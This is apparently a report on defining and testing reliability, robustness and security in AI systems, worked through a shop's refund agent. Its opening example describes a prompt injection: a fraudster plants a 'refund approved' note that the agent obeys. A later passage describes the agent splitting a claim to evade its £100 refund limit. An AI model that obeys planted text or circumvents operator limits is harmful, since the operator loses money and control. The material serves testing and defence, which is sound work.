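# Reliability, robustness and security in trustworthy AI, and how to test each

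## What reliability, robustness and security mean

Engineers, regulators and buyers judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserves trust partly by its reliability, robustness and security. A reliable system works correctly, within stated limits, over a stated period and under the conditions its builders intended. A robust system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those it was designed for, or at least fails safely. A secure system protects its data and components against loss, unauthorised access and deliberate attack. The terms overlap in ordinary speech, and published standards disagree about how to distinguish them. Testers still have to distinguish them, because a test that exposes one kind of failure can miss the others.

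Suppose a shop builds an AI customer-service agent for British customers that can look up orders and issue refunds, and one week it goes wrong three times. On Monday, a customer returns the cheaper of two shirts, priced at £40 and £30, from an order with a 10 per cent discount. The customer paid £27 for the shirt, but the agent refunds £30. On Tuesday, a French customer writes about a £3,000 sofa that arrived with a scratched leg. The shop has agreed to a small refund, which the customer writes as 27,00, using the French decimal comma. The agent pays £2,700. On Wednesday, a fraudster places an order and writes in the delivery notes that staff have approved a full refund and no return is needed. When the fraudster asks about the order, the agent looks it up, reads the note and pays.

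These failures look much the same in the accounts, because each time the shop paid out money it should have kept. The overpaid shirt is a failure of reliability, because the agent got a sum wrong on an ordinary request under the intended conditions. The sofa is a failure of robustness. The customer was honest and any French reader would have understood the figure, but the shop had not designed the agent to handle decimal commas. The delivery note is a failure of security, because somebody wrote it to make the agent pay. This trick is called prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system reads, intending to make the system act against its user or operator.

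The *model* is the trained program that takes in text and produces text. The *system* is the model together with the software, data, tools and people through which the shop uses it. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system more loosely, as any engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. But it also describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", which is a good reason to include people in the definition.

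A *component* is any part that can fail or be attacked separately. Components include the training data, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt that holds its standing instructions, the documents it consults, and the refund tool. If the order database had held the wrong discount, even a flawless model would have refunded too much for the shirt.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The official American definition is close to this. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, agents are systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on their own "in service of a specified goal". They typically consist of at least one generative model and the software that equips it with tools.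 ("Super intelligence" is the term US federal agencies now use for AI in general.)

Security has an older vocabulary, built on three aims. TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex on the European Defence Agency's site, defines them following the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27000. *Confidentiality* means that information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes. *Integrity* means that data stay unaltered and uncorrupted during collection, storage and processing. *Availability* means that authorised users can reach and use the system on demand. For the refund agent, confidentiality fails if one customer can get another's address from it. Integrity fails if someone can quietly rewrite the refund policy in the document store, and availability fails if the agent goes down on the morning of a sale.

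Writers on attacks sometimes define integrity more broadly. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev counts it as an integrity violation when an attacker causes incorrect model output. By that definition, the delivery note is a violation even though every file in the shop's database is intact. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft, classifies attacks in more detail, using criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

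### The definitions in NIST's framework

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of the framework NIST released in January 2023, takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The specification defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure ...".

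The same sentence could describe a pump, so what it means for a particular system depends on how the blanks are filled in. "The agent gets 98 per cent of refunds right" is not yet a claim about reliability, because it doesn't specify which refunds, over what period, or what counts as right.

Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that these circumstances include unanticipated uses, and that a system in an unexpected setting should perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people. The refund agent can therefore be robust against the decimal comma either by reading the figure correctly or by noticing that it is odd and passing the request to a member of staff.

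NIST groups robustness and accuracy under the heading "valid and reliable", which it shows as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It has a separate heading, "secure and resilient". NIST describes a system as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It describes a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment or use, or "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Security includes resilience, and adds measures to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks.

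NIST's definitions of resilience and robustness overlap. Degrading safely under unexpected change, which NIST includes in resilience, is very nearly what it has already called robustness, and NIST acknowledges that resilience "relates to robustness". A paragraph later, it describes resilience more narrowly, as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event. The TAID Working Group uses only a similarly narrow sense and measures it by the mean time to recovery. This sense is more useful to testers because they can measure recovery time.

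NIST is also revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to a notice on the framework's main page, but as of December 2026 it still offers the 2023 text, version 1.0, for download. NIST records that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not affect the definitions of reliability, robustness or security, but the revision may well go further. A contract that uses NIST's definition of "reliable" should therefore give the version number.

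### Where other sources draw the lines

Software engineers distinguished reliability from robustness fairly clearly before AI. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) cites definitions from two standard programming books. In Steve McConnell's *Code Complete*, a reliable system performs its functions under stated conditions whenever required, with a long average time between failures. In Bertrand Meyer's *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, robustness is the "ability of software systems to react appropriately to abnormal conditions". Meyer's definition is easier to meet than the ISO definition read literally. An agent that answers the decimal comma with "please re-enter the amount" has reacted appropriately, but it has hardly maintained its level of performance.

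Machine learning blurred this division. On ordinary input, a conventional program either meets its specification or contains a bug. ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, modifies the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary on a software-quality site. If some wrong answers on ordinary input are normal, a wrong answer on unusual input no longer looks like a different kind of event.

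Perhaps that is why the same standard treats robustness as part of reliability. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard's 2022 draft, which adds robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability alongside maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system can keep up its performance "under any circumstances", including with unseen, biased, invalid and adversarial inputs. An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is one that somebody has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Security specialists also count availability as one of their own three aims.

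Wang and colleagues point out that two other documents from the same standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 24028 and a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, reverse this nesting and treat reliability as part of robustness. After reviewing fifteen standards, they conclude that the relationship between robustness, resilience and reliability is still not fully understood. The current arrangement in ISO/IEC 25059 may also change, since ISO lists the draft second edition as in its enquiry phase, meaning it has been circulated to member bodies.

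*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, divides reliability into five risk areas. "Reliability in standard cases" concerns wrong outputs on regular input. "Robustness" concerns input that noise has corrupted or a person has manipulated, including adversarial examples. "Intercepting errors" covers input from outside the application domain, which is the range the system is supposed to process correctly. The other two areas are the quality of the system's uncertainty estimates and the handling of change over time. DIN, the German standards institute, has since used the first four as headings under reliability in its specification DIN/TS 92004, as the contents list of DIN (2024) shows.

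The Fraunhofer catalogue defines robustness more narrowly than NIST's framework does, applying it only to damaged input that the system is still meant to handle correctly. If the shop wants French customers, the decimal comma is a robustness problem, and the agent should read it correctly. If the shop serves only Britain, the same message is out of scope, and the agent should detect this and decline the message or hand it over. The two cases need different tests because the correct responses differ, but NIST's term "robustness" covers both. The catalogue also splits up the three aims of security, placing integrity and availability under "safety and security" and unwanted disclosure of personal data or trade secrets under "data protection".

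| Event | NIST | ISO/IEC 25059, as Wang and colleagues read it | Poretschkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or odd formatting in a legitimate request | Robustness, under "valid and reliable" | Robustness, a part of reliability | Robustness, a part of reliability |
| Adversarial example | Security | Robustness, a part of reliability | Robustness, a part of reliability |
| Request outside the system's purpose | Robustness, under "valid and reliable" | Robustness, a part of reliability | Intercepting errors, a part of reliability |
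| System down when customers need it | Security | Availability, a part of reliability | Safety and security |

Differences like these can leave a gap in a test plan. If the shop hires one firm to test reliability and another to test security, both could follow a respectable source and still leave out adversarial examples. This would happen if the reliability firm used NIST's chapter, which treats them as a security concern, and the security firm used the Fraunhofer catalogue, which treats them as part of reliability.

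Developers also confuse robustness with reliability. Scaramuzza surveyed the team behind a chatbot at a European technology lab and asked for an example of the system's robustness being tested in production. The developers described a benchmark on which the chatbot managed simple tasks but struggled with more complex datasets. Under most of the definitions above, trouble with harder versions of the intended task is a reliability problem.

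### One property or three

The best reason to keep the properties separate is that their failures have different causes and therefore follow different statistics. Suppose that out of 1,000 ways of phrasing a refund request, the agent mishandles two. If customers pick their phrasings roughly at random, the agent fails on 0.2 per cent of requests, which the shop may decide to accept. But a fraudster who finds one of the two bad phrasings can keep using it, and the agent will fail every time. The average failure rate over ordinary customers therefore measures reliability but not security, however many requests are sampled.

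Failures with different causes need different tests. A tester checks reliability on a sample of representative cases, and robustness by changing inputs or surroundings in a controlled way to see whether behaviour changes. To test security, the tester has to attack the system and keep adapting the attacks. Improving one score can also lower another. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, and Vassilev lists accuracy and adversarial robustness among the pairs that no one can maximise together. If the shop hardens its agent until it queries every unusual message, it will stop some fraud but annoy many honest customers, a trade-off that a single grade for "reliability" would hide.

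Responsibility usually divides along the same lines. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, gives its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI that treats operational resilience, cybersecurity and performance monitoring as separate components. Article 15 of the EU AI Act likewise lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity side by side. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, separates attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

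The case for treating robustness as part of reliability is better than it first looks. Reliability always refers to "given conditions", which someone has to write down. If the shop adds decimal commas to its list of conditions, Tuesday's robustness failure becomes a reliability failure, though nothing about the agent or the customer has changed. The boundary between the two properties therefore depends on which conditions are listed. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that because the function of an AI system is hard to specify, it is reasonable to treat robustness as part of assuring reliability. Customers who have waited three weeks for a refund would probably agree, because they don't care whether the system was designed to handle decimal commas.

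The way these properties are measured also gives some support to nesting. Wang and colleagues report one definition, from a review of machine-learning testing by Zhang and colleagues, in which robustness is the difference between a system's correctness with and without a perturbation, a controlled change to its input or surroundings. If an agent gets 98 of 100 requests right as written and 91 right after a tester has reformatted them, the gap is 7 points. Calculating that gap requires the score on the original requests, so the robustness test depends on a reliability test. Availability is another shared measure. The TAID Working Group defines it as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. An agent that runs for 500 hours on average and takes 2 hours to restore has an availability of 500/502, or about 99.6 per cent, whether a software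 bug or an attacker caused the failures. The group's list of reliability measures ranges from performance on familiar data to adversarial robustness.

The reverse nesting, with reliability inside robustness, is harder to defend. Although "any circumstances" must include the normal ones, a system can maintain its level of performance in all of them and still perform badly. For example, an agent that refuses every refund is useless, but decimal commas, misspellings and heavy traffic don't change its performance, so it counts as robust if the definition is taken literally. Zhang's measure has the same weakness, since the gap would be zero. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only alongside a reliability score that is already good enough. Poretschkin and colleagues let an assessor rate most dimensions of trustworthiness as a low concern and skip them, but never reliability, because a system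 whose errors hardly mattered might as well produce random outputs.

Nesting these properties works well in a quality model but is risky in a test plan, because a manager who sees "reliability: passed" will not know whether anybody tested the system with a planted instruction. Reporting separate results for reliability, robustness and security takes little extra work, and a reader who prefers the ISO arrangement can still combine them.

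### A working rule

The rest of this report treats a failure as a matter for security testing if someone chose the input to cause harm, whatever the conditions. Any other failure is one of reliability if it happens under the intended conditions, and one of robustness if it doesn't. For example, a customer who asks the refund agent for legal advice means no harm, but the request is outside the agent's purpose, so this is a robustness case. The agent should decline or fetch a person.

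The rule depends on the situation, and the text of the message alone may not be enough to apply it. Suppose people learn that the agent pays a hundred times too much when the amount contains a comma, and they start writing commas on purpose. The message is identical to Tuesday's, but what was a robustness failure when honest French customers sent it is now a security failure. Testers can rarely see intent, so a robustness failure that would be lucrative to exploit belongs in the security tests before anyone has exploited it.

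Sometimes an agent breaks a security control without an attacker being involved. NIST, NSA and CISA call it a control incident when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and those actions compromise limits the operator has set. They mainly have in mind highly capable agents in training and evaluation, but a small version could happen in the shop. For example, an agent that may refund at most £100 without approval could settle a £300 claim by issuing three refunds of £100. Nobody chose the input to do harm and the conditions were normal, so by the rule this is a reliability failure. Testers can look for it using ordinary claims over £100, whereas attack tests might never reveal it.

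Accidental disclosure is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an honest customer asks where a parcel is and the agent replies with a neighbour's address. The cause is a reliability failure, since nobody attacked the agent, but the shop has still lost confidentiality. The tester should record both the cause, so that engineers know which test to strengthen, and the loss, so that whoever is responsible for customer data finds out.

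The shop can't answer either question until it has written down the users, inputs, tools and conditions it intends the system to handle. Testers call this written statement the operating envelope. Without one, the shop and its supplier might have no way to settle whether the system was meant to serve a French customer with a scratched sofa.

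## Setting the limits before testing

A tester needs four documents before testing begins. The first is the operating envelope, which defines the requests the system should handle. A tester needs it to judge whether a refund was wrong, because the agent may not have been meant to handle the request at all. The second defines failure and its classes of severity. The third sets the acceptance thresholds for how well the system has to perform. The fourth is the threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want, what they can reach and how many attempts they have.

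Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an envelope and evidence. A supplier's percentage alone is missing the definition and the envelope, and those two without results are only a plan.

Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want anyone who changes the model, the prompt, a policy or a tool to document the change and retest whatever it affects. The four documents and every test result therefore need version numbers.

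### The operating envelope

After its bad week, the shop might write this envelope for the refund agent:

| Part | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Users | Customers with an order delivered to a UK address in the past 12 months, who have confirmed their identity with an emailed code |
| Requests | Order status, returns, and refunds that the published policy allows or that staff have approved in the order's approval field |
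| Inputs | Typed English, with amounts in the British format and up to about one misspelt word in twenty |
| Tools | Lookup of the customer's own orders; refunds of up to £100 per order in total, unless staff have approved more; handover to staff |
| Conditions | Up to 200 conversations at once; a working order database; damage claims making up 2 to 10 per cent of requests |
| Outside the envelope | Legal advice, orders delivered abroad, messages in other languages |

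The £100 limit applies to the whole order, so splitting a larger claim into several refunds breaks the limit. Approval counts only if it is in a field that customers can't edit, so approval in the delivery notes doesn't count. The French customer with the scratched sofa is now out of scope. But a French customer living in Leeds is in scope and may well write 27,00 in an English message, so the shop still has to test decimal commas as a departure from the expected format.

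Pan and colleagues would also include adversarial conditions in the envelope. The shop covers them in its threat model instead, because a fraudster has no reason to stay within the intended conditions.

An envelope is of limited use if the system can't tell when it is outside it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system designed only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Ideally, such a system would detect that it was outside those conditions and refuse to operate. But if the detector itself relies on machine learning, it will also make mistakes. Where possible, the shop should therefore set limits that ordinary software can check. Software can check a delivery address in a database, but only a person or a model can judge whether a message asks for legal advice. Later tests use inputs the system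 was not built for to measure how well the agent makes that judgement.

### What counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues count unacceptable processes as failures, as well as wrong outcomes. These processes include breaking a policy, acting without authority, breaching privacy and using a tool unsafely. If the agent refunds the correct £27 for a shirt without looking up the order, it has guessed, and its next guess may be wrong.

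They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This is hard to apply to a language model because, as they acknowledge, its written reasoning may be a justification written afterwards. The shop would do better to define process failures by what its logs record, such as which orders the agent opened and which tools it used before paying.

Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the case to a person. This is sensible but needs a limit, because an agent that handed over every request would never fail. For requests inside the envelope, the shop accepts a handover only if necessary information is missing or contradictory, or if the refund needs staff approval, and it counts any other handover as a minor failure.

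| Severity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Inconvenience, or a loss below £10 | The shirt refund that was £3 too high |
| Serious | A loss of £10 to £100, or a false statement about a customer's rights | Telling a customer that a faulty kettle can't be returned |
| Critical | A loss above £100, disclosure of another person's data, or an unauthorised change to records | Paying £2,700 instead of £27 |

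The classes matter because a few failures can account for most of the harm. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose that, before the shop imposed the £100 limit, the agent handled 10,000 requests. It made 300 minor errors costing £3 each on average and 10 serious ones costing £60 each, and it misread one comma, which cost £2,673. The probability of failure is 311/10,000, or 3.11 per cent. The average cost per failure is £4,173/311, or £13.42, so the risk is about 42p per request.

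This agent got 96.9 per cent of requests right, but one error caused 64 per cent of the losses. The calculation also leaves out disclosures, which have no obvious price. So the shop should investigate every critical failure individually, even when the overall percentage is high.

### Acceptance thresholds

The shop sets five thresholds:

| Threshold | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The agent handles at least 95 per cent of in-scope requests correctly | Reliability |
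| Its score falls by at most 3 percentage points under each listed change | Robustness |
| It hands at least 90 per cent of out-of-scope requests to a person | Robustness |
| The attacker in the threat model obtains no unauthorised refund or disclosure in 500 attempts | Security |
| Staff restore service and records within four hours | Availability and integrity, whatever caused the failure |

Reliability, robustness and security have no combined score. According to NIST's *AI measurement and evaluation* page, each needs its own set of measurements, and the right measurements depend on context.

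The figures should come from what the shop can tolerate. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month, a 95 per cent threshold allows 500 failures. If staff need ten minutes to fix each one, they will spend about 83 hours a month on fixes, or roughly half of one full-time job. A shop that can't spare the time needs a higher threshold. In an outline for a proposed standard on AI testing, NIST likewise starts with objectives, derives requirements from them and then turns to methods. It also warns that some things can be tested in theory but not feasibly in practice.

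The shop has to set the thresholds before it sees any results, because people who have seen a score of 93 per cent can usually find reasons to accept it. The thresholds also need more detail than the table gives. For instance, 95 correct answers out of 100 don't show that the agent's true rate is at least 95 per cent. The next section calculates how many requests the shop would need to test to show that.

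The listed changes are paraphrases, extra misspellings, decimal commas, unfamiliar date formats, an order lookup that times out and one that returns its fields in a new order. The 3-point limit applies to each change separately because an average could hide a large loss. If nine changes did no harm and a tenth lowered the score by 20 points, the average loss would be only 2 points and the agent would pass. The agent must also meet the 95 per cent threshold on the original messages. An agent that scores 96 per cent on those and 93 per cent with decimal commas passes, because the shop accepts a score below 95 per cent on less common messages.

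For out-of-scope requests, the shop asks for a handover rather than a refusal because a customer with an unusual question still needs an answer. It sets the figure at 90 per cent because unfamiliar requests are hard to recognise. The National Academies warn that detection of novelty is never perfect.

The four hours start when the service fails. If the agent stops at 2 a.m. and staff notice at 7 and restart it at 9, the repair took two hours but the outage lasted seven, so the shop has missed its threshold. Restoring the records means that every refund paid before the crash appears in them exactly once.

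### The threat model

"No unauthorised refund" means nothing as a requirement until the shop specifies the attacker. Hamin and others classify attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, which are suitable headings for a threat model. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the new edition of their NIST taxonomy focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

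The shop's attacker is a customer, or someone posing as one, with up to five accounts. They want a refund the shop doesn't owe or another customer's personal data. They can type in the chat and edit any field open to customers, including delivery notes, but they can't change the prompt, the policy documents or the software. No staff member helps them. They have read the published refund policy but not the prompt. They have 500 attempts and can adjust each one based on the previous one. An attempt is a complete conversation plus any text planted for it.

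The number of attempts greatly affects whether a test finds a weakness. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 10 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 500 attempts it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. A supplier who tried only ten attacks would probably report that none worked, despite the weakness. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may well succeed more often than these figures suggest.

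A dishonest employee or an intruder at the model's supplier could access much more than this customer can. The shop needs separate threat models for them, because an agent that withstands 500 attempts through the chat window may have no protection against someone who can edit its prompt.

### Sorting a failure

With the documents written, a tester can turn the earlier working rule into a procedure:

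1. Check the definition of failure. If the agent acted correctly, which includes making a justified handover, there is nothing to sort.
2. Find out whether someone chose the input, or interfered with a component, in order to cause harm. If so, this is a security failure.
3. Otherwise, compare the event with the envelope. It is a reliability failure if the user, request, input, tools and conditions were all inside, and a robustness failure if any of them was outside.
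4. Record the severity, the cause, and any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
5. If a fraudster could profit by repeating the event, add it to the security tests as well.

Pan and colleagues offer four levels for classifying the cause of an incident: a technical component, the loop in which an agent chooses and checks its actions, the agent's conduct, and the wider network and its governance. One incident can involve several levels. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. No single part appears to have failed in isolation.

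An invented fact is usually a reliability failure. Suppose a customer asks an ordinary question under normal conditions, and the agent tells her she has 60 days to return a coat when the policy allows 30. Pan and colleagues cite a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. If the customer had instead asked about a rival shop's return period and the agent had made up an answer, this would be a robustness failure, because the agent should have recognised that the question was out of scope.

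Gradual change in customer behaviour is harder to classify, because each request may look normal. Suppose the agent handles 97 per cent of routine requests correctly but only 80 per cent of damage claims. When damage claims make up 5 per cent of requests, its overall score is 96.15 per cent. If the shop changes courier and damage claims rise to 30 per cent of requests, the score falls to 91.9 per cent, although the agent handles each type of request as well as before. The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging, where a system trained at a university hospital is used at another hospital with a very different mix of patients. Each mishandled damage claim is still a reliability failure, since the agent should be able to handle such claims. The fall below 95 per cent is a robustness failure, because damage claims now exceed the 2 to 10 per cent range in the envelope.

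The envelope also determines how to classify failures caused by typing errors. A request for a "refnud" is well within it, so failing to understand that request is a reliability failure. Failing to understand a message with half its words garbled is a robustness failure. A mistyped order number that belongs to someone else could do more damage, since revealing that person's address would be a critical failure.

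The fraudster's planted delivery note is a security failure. If a member of staff pastes "full refund approved, no return needed" into the notes of the wrong order by mistake, and the agent pays, that is a reliability failure. The envelope allows approval only through the approval field, and the agent should be able to read an ordinary order without treating notes as permission. Under step 5, this case also belongs in the security tests.

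A server outage can be a reliability, robustness or security failure. It is a reliability failure if the server crashes with 150 conversations open, a robustness failure if it crashes when a sale brings in 600, and a security failure if someone floods it with traffic to take it down. The shop loses availability in all three cases, and the four-hour threshold applies to each.

### Envelopes that spoil the result

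The result of this procedure depends heavily on the envelope, and a supplier who is paid for good scores has a reason to make it narrow. For example, the envelope might cover only customers who quote their order number, state the exact refund due and spell everything correctly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 real messages qualify, and the agent correctly handles 588 of those and 300 of the other 400. Its real success rate is 88.8 per cent, but the supplier can report 98 per cent and dismiss 100 of the 112 failures as "misuse".

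The shop can guard against too narrow an envelope by measuring what share of real messages falls inside it, which here is 60 per cent. The threshold for out-of-scope requests also helps. If the other 400 messages really are out of scope, the agent should have handed at least 360 of them to staff. An agent that answered them all itself fails that threshold, and one that handed them over would leave the shop with hundreds of messages to answer.

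An envelope can also be too wide to test. Nobody could draw a representative sample of "any customer, in any language, about anything we sell". Twenty languages, 50 kinds of request, 10 product categories and 5 contact channels make 50,000 combinations, so a test of 1,000 messages would leave at least 49,000 untried.

Even a sensible envelope contains more cases than anyone can test. The National Academies point out that engineers can't collect data for every possible input, so they have to assume that a case between two familiar ones will get a response between theirs. That assumption failed for the refund agent when one comma turned £27 into £2,700. Testers should look for places where a small change in the message causes a large change in the payment, and either test them directly or move them outside the envelope.

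### Draft guides from NIST

Two NIST drafts from 2026 can help turn aims into tests. One of them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), sets out a method for designing an assessment around a particular system and its purpose. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks that they built the right system. An agent that handled 97 per cent of refunds correctly could pass verification but fail validation if most customers wanted exchanges.

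*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The shop would begin with its aims, such as paying every refund it owes and no others. It would then choose measurements, run the tests and work out what the results mean for its decision. In NIST's vocabulary, "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. For the refund agent, a block might be refund accuracy, an event might be a batch of customer messages, and a tool might be the script that compares each payment with the policy.

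The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, thinks this is a strength, because organisations can become very good at completing assessments without learning whether they assessed the right risk. He reports that the draft also warns that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a supplier who had seen the shop's test messages could tune the agent to them. But without a standard list, the shop learns very little from a supplier's statement that it "used TEVV-Athlon" until the shop sees the thresholds and the envelope.

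AI 800-2 is narrower. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, but accepts that these benchmarks can't meet every objective. They suit the shop's 95 per cent threshold and its listed changes, but a fixed set of questions is a poor substitute for an attacker who adapts. NAAIMES (2026), an international guide to evaluation, excludes both adversarial "red-team" testing and evaluations of agents. It refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for the extra problems that agent evaluations raise.

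Neither NIST draft was final in early December 2026. NIST published AI 800-2 on 30 January and closed comments on 31 March, then published TEVV-Athlon on 7 August and closed comments on 6 October. NIST has begun a new series, so the final versions may have different numbers, and a search for only "AI 800-2" could miss its replacement. NIST's attack taxonomy, previously in the AI 100-2 series, is now SP 2400-102, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft numbered SP 2400-801.

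## Testing reliability on representative cases

The shop can use the envelope and a threshold of 95 per cent to test whether the refund agent is reliable. The tester draws cases from the envelope, keeps them away from anyone who trains or tunes the agent, checks the answer key and runs the agent. The tester then uses the score to calculate a range of plausible values for the agent's true success rate. The agent passes if the lower end of that range is at least 95 per cent.

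Suppose the agent handles 384 of 400 requests correctly. Its score of 96 per cent is one point above the 95 per cent threshold, but that isn't enough to pass it, because an agent with a true success rate of only 94.5 per cent would do at least this well about one time in nine.

### Why the test has to be statistical

A programmer can read ordinary refund software line by line and may be able to prove that it follows the policy, but nobody can do this for a language model. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) starts from this difference. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and slightly different settings can produce a very different model. The model may get an input wrong even if it handles similar ones well, and nobody can predict this by analysing the training. The paper concludes that testers have to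 measure how often a model fails by trying it on random cases from its intended use.

Nessler and colleagues give the example of a knife that its makers "trained" on apples, broccoli and watermelons, but that squashes crooked cucumbers. A buyer would want to know how likely the knife is to fail when used for cooking in a private household in Europe, and that likelihood would be different in a commercial kitchen. They therefore call for a precise definition of the domain, minimum performance levels based on a risk analysis, and a test on independent random cases. They consider human oversight, logging and defences against attack important, but secondary.

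They criticised the 2023 draft of the EU AI Act for demanding, in their view, a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. One of them worked for the certification company TÜV Austria, so they had some professional interest in testing. Their argument is still sound for averages, because paperwork can't show how often an agent gets refunds right. Their ranking is more doubtful, because a random sample is likely to miss rare and expensive failures.

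### Drawing the cases

No formula covers everything customers might send, so Nessler and colleagues suggest describing in words how someone could collect one random case at a time. The shop might take every message from the past three months, remove those outside the envelope, and pick 400 at random, with no more than one from any customer.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose an image classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94 per cent, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure for pictures taken there is 90.7 per cent.

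Software testers often choose similar numbers of each kind of case to make sure they cover every kind. Suppose the shop's tester does this with 200 routine requests and 200 damage claims, and the agent handles 97 and 80 per cent of them correctly, as before. The raw score is 354 out of 400, or 88.5 per cent. Weighting the two rates by the real mix, with damage claims at 5 per cent, gives the 96.15 per cent calculated earlier. Wiesbrock recommends this kind of reweighting for old test results, but warns that it also changes their statistical significance, so the tester can't treat the new figure as a score on 400 random cases.

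A shop that hasn't opened yet has no messages to sample, so it has to estimate how common each kind of request will be and how they are connected, for instance that sofas lead to more damage claims than shirts. Wiesbrock offers a method for building such estimates, with driverless trains as the main example, and reports that even rough estimates work significantly better than ignoring frequency.

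The limit of one message per customer keeps the cases independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a lack of independence in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, since a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. If 100 customers sent four messages each and r is 0.5, the 400 messages are equivalent to 160 independent ones.

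Longer conversations are harder to sample because the customer's second message in an old transcript answers the previous agent, and the new agent may write something else. Nessler and colleagues think that testers can measure responses to typical first messages, but that it is nearly impossible to predict what a user could get by deliberately steering the rest of the conversation. To test conversations with ordinary customers, the shop can sample opening requests and have staff play the customer from there.

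### Keeping the cases unseen

An agent can score well on cases it has seen and still do poorly on new ones. Nessler and colleagues insist that no information about the test cases may reach the training process, through either the data or what the engineers know. They want testers to draw the sample after training ends, and they reject fixed test sets for certification because the contents would eventually leak.

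The shop's test cases are most likely to leak into the agent through its prompt. Suppose an engineer reads the agent's 16 failures, adds a line to the prompt for each one, and runs the same 400 cases again. A score of 100 per cent would show that the engineer had fixed those 16 failures, but the shop would need a fresh sample to find out whether the agent had improved on other requests.

Even widely used tests leak into training data, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). OpenAI published it in August 2024, and AI companies regularly quoted their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one. The tasks were public, and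 models had trained on some of the solutions.

A neutral body can reduce the problem by keeping the test data private. NIST (2026) has started a programme in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on data that nobody outside can use for training. When NIST published its road map in July, the programme had only three tests and results from one model. The shop is in a better position than most because its customers' messages are private and new ones arrive every day. It only has to avoid sharing the test messages with its supplier.

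### Checking the answer key

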